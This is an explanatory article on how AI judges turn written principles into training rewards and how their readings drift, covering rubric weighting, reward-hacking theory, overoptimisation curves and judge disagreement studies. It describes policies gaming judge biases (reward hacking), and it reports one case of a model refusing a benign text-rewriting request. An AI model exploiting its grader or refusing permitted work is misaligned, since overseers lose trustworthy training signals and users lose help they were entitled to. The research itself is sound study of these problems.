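# How the reading of written principles drifts when AI judges grade instruction following

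## How an AI judge turns written principles into a training signal

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, then learns to behave as an assistant in a stage called post-training. Much of post-training relies on scores. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For arithmetic or computer code, the grader can be a program that checks the result. No program can check whether a summary is clear or a refusal is polite, so developers at first turned to people to judge such qualities. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers train a model that can follow a user's question, then collect human preferences between answers and fit a scoring model to them, and finally optimise the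 language model against that scoring model.

Collecting human comparisons of answers is slow and expensive. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), working at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional AI* that training usually needs at least tens of thousands of them. They showed that a language model working from a short list of written principles could supply the comparisons about harmfulness instead. According to Lambert, Anthropic has kept using the method for its Claude models, and from late 2024 developers adopted a related one, in which an AI model grades each answer against a checklist written for that prompt. In all such training, the grader has to interpret a text, and the trained model learns from that interpretation.

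The *policy* is the model being trained. The *judge* is the AI model whose scores or preferences become the *reward*, the number that each training update is meant to increase. A *reward model* is a judge trained on comparisons to give an answer a single score. A *principle* is a written statement of how answers should be, such as a line in a constitution or an instruction typed by a user. A judge's *reading* of a principle is what the judge counts as satisfying it in practice, across all the answers it might see. The judge's verdicts define its reading, and they may not match the explanations it writes.

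### From a comparison to an update

Each training example is a preference pair, made up of one prompt and two answers, with one answer marked as better. Developers usually turn these pairs into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. An answer has a 50% chance of winning if the scores are equal and about a 73% chance if its score is higher by one. A reward model learns scores that make the recorded choices likely, and reinforcement learning then raises the policy's average score, minus a penalty for straying from the model it started as. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says the penalty is there partly to keep the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

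Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It adjusts the policy's weights to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The pairs that the policy still orders wrongly have the most influence on the update.

The other recurring method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

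Both methods pass on only comparisons between answers. If a judge overrates every answer in a group by the same amount, the subtraction removes the error, so an error affects training only when it raises some answers' scores more than others'. The division, however, can magnify small errors. If fifteen answers score 0.80 and one scores 0.85, that one gets the same normalised score as it would if the other fifteen had scored 0.20, because the spread shrinks along with the lead. A slight bias in the judge can therefore affect training as much as a real difference in quality when nothing else separates the answers.

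### Constitutional AI

The method of Bai and colleagues has two stages, and an AI model interprets the principles in both. In the first, the researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that invite harmful answers, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model complied. They then asked it to criticise its answer against a principle and rewrite it. They did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, and fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers. This stage produces no scores, but the model's interpretation already affects training, because the rewritten answers contain whatever it took the principle to require. The researchers noticed that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but that the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

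In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, the judge, receives the conversation, a randomly drawn principle and the two answers, labelled (A) and (B). One of the principles asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The prompt ends just before the letter of the better answer, and the researchers record the probability that the judge gives to each letter. If the two probabilities, scaled to add up to one, are 0.8 for (A) and 0.2 for (B), the training data record an 80% preference for (A).

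These comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, train a reward model, and the policy then trains against that model. The principles themselves are not used in this last step. The policy receives only a score from a model that has learned to imitate the feedback model's choices, averaged over 16 principles. Bai and colleagues describe the stage as distilling "LM interpretations of a set of principles".

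Developers also decide how much weight the judge's interpretation carries in training. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them learned to give extreme responses. The researchers got better behaviour by clamping the probabilities to between 40 and 60%. The reward model therefore still learned which response the judge preferred, but received very little information about how confident the judge was.

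### Self-rewarding training

In Constitutional AI, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the separate judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the gradings, but the researchers kept only those whose order agreed with human rankings.

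From there the model supplied its own training signal. It wrote four answers to each new prompt, then followed a grading prompt to mark each one on a written scale of five cumulative points, from relevance up to an answer "impeccably tailored" to the question. The model wrote a short justification and then a score, and that score turned the written principle into a number. Because scores varied between attempts, the researchers had the model grade each answer three times and took the average. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, and the researchers dropped the prompt if the two tied. DPO on 3,964 such pairs turned the first model, M1, into M2. M2 then wrote and graded its own answers, and 6,942 pairs from that round produced M3.

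Much of the scale is open to interpretation. The fourth point goes to an answer "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", which describes style as much as quality, and nobody outside the training loop decides whether a given answer fits that description. Human rankings play no part in training after the seed examples. How the quality of such a judge changes over several rounds is a question for experiments.

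A single model can supply both the policy and a fixed judge. In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write answers and to pick the better of two by producing a single letter. They then made two copies and trained one as the policy, while the other stayed frozen and judged pairs of answers that the first one wrote.

### Rubrics and the weighted score

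A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks into a score. Lambert reprints a rubric for a user who plays a museum curator and wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. It tags as a hard rule that the answer includes exactly five distinct artifacts, which anyone can count. It gives the same tag to the requirement that the answer "conveys a sense of intrigue and mystery", which can't be checked by counting.

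Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, at the data company Scale AI, used rubrics to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each question with a reference answer in front of them, and labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. During training the policy wrote 16 answers per question, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged them, and GRPO made the update. The formula for the score is

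$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *w<sub>j</sub>* the weight of criterion *j*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* equals 1 if the judge counts that criterion as met and 0 if it does not. The weights were 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. The researchers phrased pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so that avoiding one earns its weight.

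A rubric for a medical question might have one criterion of each kind: name the right diagnosis (1.0), explain which test confirms it (0.7), be concise (0.3), and avoid recommending a dangerous drug (0.9). The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that names the diagnosis and avoids the drug, but is long-winded and leaves out the test, scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. An answer with the wrong diagnosis that meets the other three criteria gets the same score, so training rewards both equally. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the term "compensation" for cases like this, where easy criteria make up for a missed critical one.

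The judge scores each criterion separately, and the arithmetic that combines the scores can be inspected. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. That version did better in their tests, but the judge then decides how to weigh the criteria. The weighted sum is still the default, though later work has varied it. Some developers give undesirable behaviour a negative weight, and some, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) recounts, replace the yes or no with the judge's probability that the criterion holds.

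Before any grading, a model usually writes the rubric, which adds another step of interpretation because the model has to decide what the user is asking for.

### One instruction, two readings

Suppose a user pastes in a report on moving a hospital's patient records to a new supplier and types, "Summarise this report for a busy reader and mention all the main risks." The report's four main risks are lost records, cost overruns, untrained staff and dependence on a single supplier. The rubric gives 1.0 for stating the report's recommendation, 1.0 for each main risk mentioned, and 0.7 for staying under 150 words, for a total of 5.7.

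Two judges apply the principle. The naming judge counts a risk as mentioned when its name appears, while the explaining judge counts it only when the summary tells the reader what could go wrong and why that matters. The policy writes three answers, all of which state the recommendation. The bare list is short and names the four risks in one line. The partial explanation explains three risks and omits the fourth, and the full explanation covers all four. Both explanations exceed the length limit.

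| Answer | Naming judge: score | Naming judge: normalised | Explaining judge: score | Explaining judge: normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list | 1.00 | +1.15 | 0.30 | −1.35 |
| Partial explanation | 0.70 | −1.29 | 0.70 | +0.31 |
| Full explanation | 0.88 | +0.14 | 0.88 | +1.04 |

The normalised columns show the values GRPO would use if these three answers were the whole group. The bare list gets the strongest upward push under the naming judge and the strongest downward push under the explaining judge. If DPO uses the best and worst answers, the naming judge's pair teaches the policy to prefer the bare list to the partial explanation, while the explaining judge's pair teaches it to prefer the full explanation to the bare list.

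The judges give the same scores to two of the three answers. If the untrained policy rarely writes bare lists, the two judges will seem interchangeable when compared on its ordinary output. Training with the naming judge then makes bare lists common because they get the top score. The naming judge's reading is defensible, since "mention" ordinarily means "name" and a busy reader may well want a list.

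Real cases are less tidy than this example, but the pattern is fairly common. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion but all three judges on a stronger panel, not used in training, rejected it. In about one in six of these cases, the response made the main claim but left out the required rationale, contrast or qualifier.

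### Three gaps

The user presumably wanted someone to be able to act on the summary. The difference between that wish and the word "mention" is a wording gap, which no judge can close from the text alone. The difference between the wording and what a particular judge credits is a reading gap. What the policy learns from the scores may also differ from the judge's reading, which is a learning gap.

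*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates ambiguity in how people formulate rules from ambiguity in how they apply them. It argues that legal systems deal with both, while current training methods have no mechanism for either. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models with courts. Drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, it explains that rules for the future are incomplete because their makers know too little about future facts and have not fully settled what they want. The comparison is useful but limited, because a court gives reasons and its past rulings bind later ones, whereas in the three pipelines above a judge's verdict on one answer does not constrain its verdict on the next.

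The wording gap and the reading gap need different fixes, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to measure them separately. If the training judge and the stronger panel disagree when applying the same rubric to the same answers, the problem is in the judging. If strong judges prefer one answer with the rubric and another without it, the rubric has left something out.

The learning gap is harder to identify. Bai and colleagues reported that after too much training their policy answered most hostile prompts with stock reassurance, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Perhaps the feedback model favoured warmth, the reward model exaggerated a mild preference, or the policy found one safe phrase and kept using it. We can't tell which from the finished model. A learning gap can also do good, since a policy that never produces the bare list during training will not learn to write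 it, however highly the naming judge would score it. The penalty for straying from the starting model helps to keep the policy from producing that list.

### Two forms of drift

*Reading drift* is a growing distance between what a principle was meant to ask and what training rewards. It takes two forms.

In policy-side drift, the judge stays the same while the policy's answers change. The naming judge gives a bare list 1.00 on both the first and last days of training, but bare lists go from rare to common, so a growing share of the reward goes to answers on which the judge and the user would disagree. The *training score*, the reward from the judge used in training, keeps rising. If it rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls, the result is *reward hacking*. Gunjal and colleagues and Lee and colleagues use frozen judges, so their set-ups are open only to this form of drift.

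In judge-side drift, the judge's verdicts change, so the same summary gets a different score in a later round. Self-rewarding training allows this by design, because M1 grades the answers that train M2, and M2 grades the answers that train M3. It can also happen with a separate judge. *DeepSeekMath* tried retraining its reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data, because an old reward model may no longer be able to supervise a changed policy. The labels came from checking whether mathematical answers were correct, which tied the reward model to a standard outside the training loop, but no such check exists for a phrase like "for a busy reader".

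A change in the judge may be an improvement, since its reading may move closer to what the author meant. Having each version of the judge rescore a fixed set of old answers detects such a change, though not whether it is for the better. If the scores hold steady, any drift comes from the policy.

When the judge and the policy both change during training, each can influence the other, which is called *co-adaptation*. Suppose the naming judge and the policy are one model, as in self-rewarding training. A round of DPO makes that model more likely to write bare lists, and the updated model then grades the next round's summaries. It may or may not credit bare lists more readily than before. Finding out requires a *reference judge*, a stronger judge or panel kept out of training, because the model's own answers and scores can't show whether its grading has changed.

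## Formal accounts of why training moves a model toward the judge's reading

A judge's score mixes what the author of a principle wanted with whatever else the judge happens to reward, and training raises the mixture. Formal accounts of reward hacking start by separating the parts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score that a judge *J* gives to an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as a sum:

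$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\varepsilon$$

The first term is real quality, meaning what the principle was meant to ask for. *B* is bias, the judge's systematic tendency to overrate or underrate answers with certain features. The last term is noise, which varies at random from one grading to the next. Reward hacking, on this account, is the situation in which the average bias in the policy's answers rises with training time *t* while their average quality does not:

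$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[B]>0\quad\text{while}\quad\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}]\le 0$$

A misreading of a principle belongs in *B*, because it recurs. If the naming judge from the hospital example graded the bare list a hundred times, it would give full marks every time for mentioning the risks. Averaging three gradings, as Yuan and colleagues did, cuts the variance of independent noise to a third but does not reduce the error from a misreading.

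The policy can also learn to write answers that the judge's bias favors, but it can't learn to get lucky scores, because luck isn't tied to any feature of the text. A lucky score makes one answer slightly more probable, and the next batch is as likely to push the other way. Bare lists get a bonus in every batch, so the pushes add up.

One can make the equation true for any judge and any notion of quality by calling the average gap between them *B*, so it predicts something only when someone adds an assumption about how *B* varies across answers. Nobody can observe the quality term directly, which is why Wang and colleagues built experiments that plant a known bias in a judge. The equation also assumes that whoever wrote "mention all the main risks" wanted one definite thing. And the definition of hacking excludes a case that sounds common, in which a policy moves toward the judge's reading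 while quality rises slowly and bias rises much faster.

### Picking the best of sixteen

The simplest way to optimise against a judge is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the judge keeps the one it scores highest. Suppose there are 16 answers, whose quality and bias are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and there is no noise. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.118. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer has an expected score of about 1.97.

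A result that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the split. When quality and error are independent, normal and zero on average, the expected quality of an answer with score *s* is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{bias})}$$

Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores here, so 1.58 of the winner's expected score is quality and 0.39 is bias. If bias varies as much as quality does, the expected score rises to 2.50, but only half of that, 1.25, is quality. The worse judge therefore gives a higher score to a worse answer, which is a good reason not to compare training scores across judges.

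In this model, though, more selection always increases quality. Gao and colleagues point out that, without some other effect, real quality could never fall as the training score rose. Hacking in the strict sense therefore requires different assumptions. The table shows the effects of two changes to the assumptions, worked out for the same 16 candidates.

| Standard deviations among the candidates | Winner's score | Quality part | Bias part |
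|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 1, bias 0.5, independent | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| Quality 1, bias 1, independent | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Quality 0.2, bias 0.5, independent | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Quality 1, bias 2, correlation −0.75 | 2.50 | −0.62 | 3.12 |

With a quality spread of 0.2, the policy already answers about equally well every time. Most of the remaining variation in score comes from the judge's bias, so selection acts mainly on that bias. GRPO magnifies these score differences by dividing by the standard deviation.

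When the correlation between bias and quality is −0.75, the features that the judge overrates tend to make answers worse. The naming judge fits this case if the reader wants explanations, because a bare list's brevity earns it marks but also makes it uninformative. The winner's score is 2.50, the same as in the evenly split case, but its quality is below the average of the 16. In this normal model, selection lowers quality only if bias is negatively correlated with quality and varies more than quality does.

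Estimating these standard deviations for a real judge requires some outside measure of quality. The model also covers only one round of selection from a fixed set. In training, the policy's outputs change, which changes the standard deviations and the correlation.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The penalty for straying from the starting model is usually a *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average, over the answers the trained policy writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the policy than under the starting model. For example, if the policy wrote only a set of answers that together made up one sixteenth of the starting model's output, and kept their relative proportions, the KL would be log 16, or 2.77.

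The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e<sup>λ·score</sup>, where a weaker penalty means a larger λ. In the normal model, where quality and bias are independent, this raises average quality by λ times the variance of quality, and average bias by λ times the variance of bias. With standard deviations of 1 for quality and 0.5 for bias, the policy gains four units of quality for each unit of bias. The strength of the penalty changes the size of both gains but not their ratio.

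Normally distributed errors do less harm because extreme values are so rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied judge errors with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error above some size shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the starting model writes answers scoring above *t* with probability 1/*t*². A policy that writes answers scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises its average score by at least about 10, with a KL from the starting model of only about 0.08. A policy that writes answers scoring above 10,000 one time in a thousand gains as much, with a KL of about 0.01. If the probability had fallen exponentially, as e<sup>−t</sup>, either policy would have had a KL of about 10.

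Kwa and colleagues prove the general version. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL arbitrarily close to zero, but quality no better than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model but very occasionally writes something the judge scores extremely high, so it incurs almost no KL penalty.

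They also prove a reassuring counterpart. If error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit. This result depends on independence, and it is not enough for the judge's error to average zero at every level of quality. In one of their counterexamples, the judge meets that weaker condition but errs only on answers whose quality is within one standard deviation of the average, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Selecting for ever higher scores then leads to answers of average quality, because nearly all the very high scores go to middling answers that the judge happens to overrate. A test for average overrating or underrating at each level of quality would not detect this problem.

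Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models to see whether real judges have heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. They then searched for strings of tokens that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of over 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

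The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues caution that training may not find them. The theorem is also less relevant to rubrics than to reward models, whose scores have no upper limit. A weighted rubric score lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot have a heavy tail. This rules out the catastrophic case, but the limit did not prevent the naming judge from giving the bare list 1.00.

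### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how real quality changes as a policy trains harder against an imperfect judge. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers and treated its scores as real quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as judges. As policies trained against these judges, the judges' scores kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the training score still rises and real quality stalls or falls.

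They fitted the gold score *R* as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL between the trained policy and the starting one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the method and the judge. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for easy arithmetic, the gold score in the best-of-*n* formula peaks at 1 when *d* is 2 (a KL of 4) and returns to its starting level when *d* is 4 (a KL of 16). The logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula makes the decline more gradual. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

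They connect the first constant to the kind of loss in the selection example, where part of every gain in score comes from error. They think β mostly reflects the judge's mistakes on answers unlike any in its training data, which the example leaves out. If longer answers were always better in that data, a judge may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. In their experiments, β shrank steadily as the judge got bigger. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

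At a given KL, adding a KL penalty raised training scores but left gold scores about the same, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend heavily on their training settings. KL was also a poor measure for comparing optimisation across methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for a similar amount of optimisation.

These curves date from 2022 and the GPT-3 generation of models, and their rise-and-fall pattern has held up better than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the analysis to DPO and similar algorithms, using the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers as a proxy for gold quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in *d*, which has the same shape as the best-of-*n*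 formula, fitted about as well, so the data were not enough to distinguish the two.

Gao and colleagues found no neat law for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and prove two ceilings on the quality that training can add:

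- A policy with a KL budget of *K* can't gain more than σ√(2*K*), however good the judge.
- A judge fitted to *M* comparisons has information about at most 2*M* answers, and the best of 2*M* normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2*M*) above average.

Up to constants, the achievable gain is therefore √min(log *M*, *K*). Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data, √(log *M*), by only about 40%, and a KL budget *K* that grows faster than log *M* risks overoptimisation.

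They tested the dependence on data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest judge, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and log *M* explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels log *M* did marginally better. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. They selected or reweighted answers from a pool of 8,192 per prompt rather than training policies by reinforcement learning.

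All of these experiments define quality as whatever one large gold model prefers, so if that model misreads a principle, the misreading counts as quality and does not show up in the curves. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup does not capture the gap between labels and human intent, and add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately. These judges also differ from the ones that grade against written principles. A small reward model errs partly because it has seen too few comparisons, but a general language model that reads a rubric from its prompt was never fitted to *M* comparisons of this kind, and it's not clear what would correspond to *M* for it. The law does apply to the reward model in Constitutional AI, which more comparisons would bring closer to the feedback model's reading of the principles, whether or not that reading is right.

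### A loop in which the judge moves

The obvious response to a judge that fails on unfamiliar answers is to refit it on the policy's latest ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) give an algorithm for this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy writes two answers to every prompt, a labeller marks the better one, the developers refit the judge on the labelled pairs, and the policy trains against the refitted judge. Their labeller is a gold reward model that stays fixed throughout.

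Under the simplifying assumptions that α and β stay constant and the distances covered in each round add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a total distance *d* into *k* rounds of such refitting adds β·*d*·log *k* to the final gold score. Fresh labels therefore reduce only the errors that β represents, not those in α.

Wolf and colleagues observe that the loop is a case of *performative prediction*, in which a model's predictions change the data it is later applied to. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their example of a strategic case is a bank that scores loan applicants. Once the bank adopts a scoring rule, applicants change whatever raises their scores, and the bank has to refit the rule. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. In our case the judge is the bank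 and the policy is the applicant.

A model is *performatively stable* if refitting it on the data that result from its use gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data change only slightly when the model changes. If the data change too much, refitting may never converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so the refitted model alternates between 1 and 0. Similarly, a judge that overrates lists might lead the policy to produce too many of them, learn to punish lists, then lead the policy to produce rambling prose, and so on. Wolf and colleagues think the data generally change too much to meet Perdomo's condition when a policy is trained on a reward model, because a small change in the reward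 model can produce a large change in the policy. Convergence is then not guaranteed, but it may still happen.

Stability is also a weaker property than it sounds. A stable judge agrees with its labels on the answers the policy currently writes, but those answers may still be bad and the labels may be wrong.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses refitting when the labels mix an outside signal with the model's own prediction. Let *f<sub>t</sub>* be the judge's scores in round *t* and *f*\* the scores an outside labeller would give. If a share *w* of the label comes from outside and the rest from the judge itself, his update rule becomes

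$$f_{t+1}=w\,f^{*}+(1-w)\,f_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f_t-f^{*}=(1-w)^t\,(f_0-f^{*})$$

Each round removes a fraction *w* of the remaining disagreement with the outside labeller, where *w* is the share of the signal that comes from outside. After ten rounds, 0.1% of the original disagreement is left when *w* is one half, and 35% when *w* is one tenth. In both cases the disagreement eventually goes to zero, wherever the judge started.

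With no outside labels, *w* is 0 and the rule becomes *f<sub>t+1</sub>* = *f<sub>t</sub>*. Every judge is then stable, including any that misreads its principles. In the naming judge's case, the policy learns to write bare lists, the judge labels them as mentioning all the risks, and refitting finds no disagreement to correct. The judge predicts its own labels without error and the policy scores full marks, so neither measure reveals the misreading. If a labeller who wanted explanations marked the same lists down, the refitted judge would score them lower, and training would move the policy away from them.

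Outside labels pull the judge toward the labeller's reading, which may not be the author's. If the labeller is a stronger AI model that also takes "mention" to mean "name", the loop converges on that reading. The correction can also be uneven. Hardt lets the strength of the outside signal vary from one input to another, and in the simplest version of his model each input then evolves separately. If outside checks cover the word limit but not whether a summary suits "a busy reader", the judge's reading of the word limit improves but its reading of "a busy reader" does not change.

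Hardt's proofs assume that every kind of answer keeps some chance of appearing and that each refit has unlimited data. A policy that has stopped writing explanations breaks the first assumption. The outside labeller then compares only bare lists with each other, so its labels give no information about the value of a good explanation. Outside labels are most useful while the policy still writes several kinds of answer.

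The model also doesn't cover the case where a judge shares its weights with the policy, as in self-rewarding training. In Hardt's more general rule, the judge's own scores re-enter the labels with a feedback strength *b*, which need not equal 1 − *w*. With no outside signal, a *b* of 1.05 would enlarge an initial tilt toward lists by 63% in ten rounds, and a *b* of 0.95 would shrink it by 40%. Mathematics alone doesn't determine which value is closer to a real model's.

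If *b* and the outside signal stay constant, the scores from three successive versions of a judge are enough to estimate both. Suppose the three versions score the same set of old bare lists at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75 on average. The second change is half the first, so *b* is 0.5, the outside labels contribute 0.35 per round, and the scores will converge to 0.70. If either *b* or the outside signal changes between rounds, this calculation can't separate them.

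## How differently AI judges read the same principle

Formal accounts of reward hacking assume that a judge has some bias but don't specify how large it is. Researchers can't measure that bias directly when the principle is vague, so they instead give several judges the same principle and answers, with no training involved, and count how often the verdicts differ.

### Fifty-six rules and five judges

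In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, researchers paraphrased 56 lines of Anthropic's constitution for Claude into rules of the form "Your response must...". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, each judged whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations from the public WildChat collection complied with each rule.

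For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, the share was over 85%. One requires the answer to recognise a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

Five judges who shared one reading, but each departed from it at random in 13% of conversations, would still disagree about half the time. For them to fail to be unanimous 85% of the time, each would have to depart from it at random in nearly a third of conversations, which is harder to attribute to carelessness. Much of the dissent is probably about relevance. Most people's chats have nothing to do with equality or the benefit of humanity. The rules don't specify whether an answer about, say, a spreadsheet formula complies by default or fails because it expresses no desire for either,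 so each judge has to decide.

The researchers also checked which way each judge leans without guidance on how to interpret a rule. They had the judges apply the rules once narrowly, following the literal wording, and once broadly, following the apparent purpose. Where the two readings led to opposite verdicts, they checked which one matched the judge's unguided verdict. All five judges leaned broad on average, some more than others, but the leaning depended on the rule. Most of them read the rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity and racism narrowly, while the broad reading dominated entirely for the rule about minimising existential risks. So a developer can't use a single correction for a judge's leaning across all rules. Counting disagreements between judges also won't reveal a leaning that all five share.

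### Three stronger judges and one long document

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used more capable judges and a much more detailed text, OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The researchers generated requests that pit one value against another, such as a request for a punchy paragraph, with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. OpenAI models answered the requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each received the whole Model Spec and marked the answers compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

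Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. On average, two judges gave the same verdict about 72% of the time, but judges who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges' kappa was 0.42, which researchers conventionally call moderate.

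Some of this is a difference in strictness. Two judges can agree on what makes an answer better but set different thresholds for compliance. The published rates are enough to calculate how many disagreements go in each direction.

| Pair of judges | Same verdict | Only the first flags | Only the second flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
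| o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 11.1% | 12.1% |

If Claude were just a stricter version of o3, the 9.9% would be close to zero. The last row is the clearest case, since o3 and Gemini flag almost the same share of answers but disagree on nearly a quarter of them, about equally in both directions.

Zhang and colleagues read the judges' disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights. In one case, a parent asks for a home-school science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, and the model supplies a detailed one. o3 passed the response because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because deliberately omitting two well-established theories conflicts with the spec's requirement of factual accuracy. In another case, a user wants a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis,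 and the model declines. Gemini accepted the refusal, citing a passage that lets the model push back on requests that go against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet thought the model should have helped, because the spec allows it to transform text that the user provides.

These requests are deliberately hard, so the judges would presumably agree more often on everyday ones. Still, the choice of judge can change the overall results a lot. Among the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models gave a non-compliant or ambiguous answer in 9.7% of cases if a majority of judges had to object, and in 49.4% if one objection was enough.

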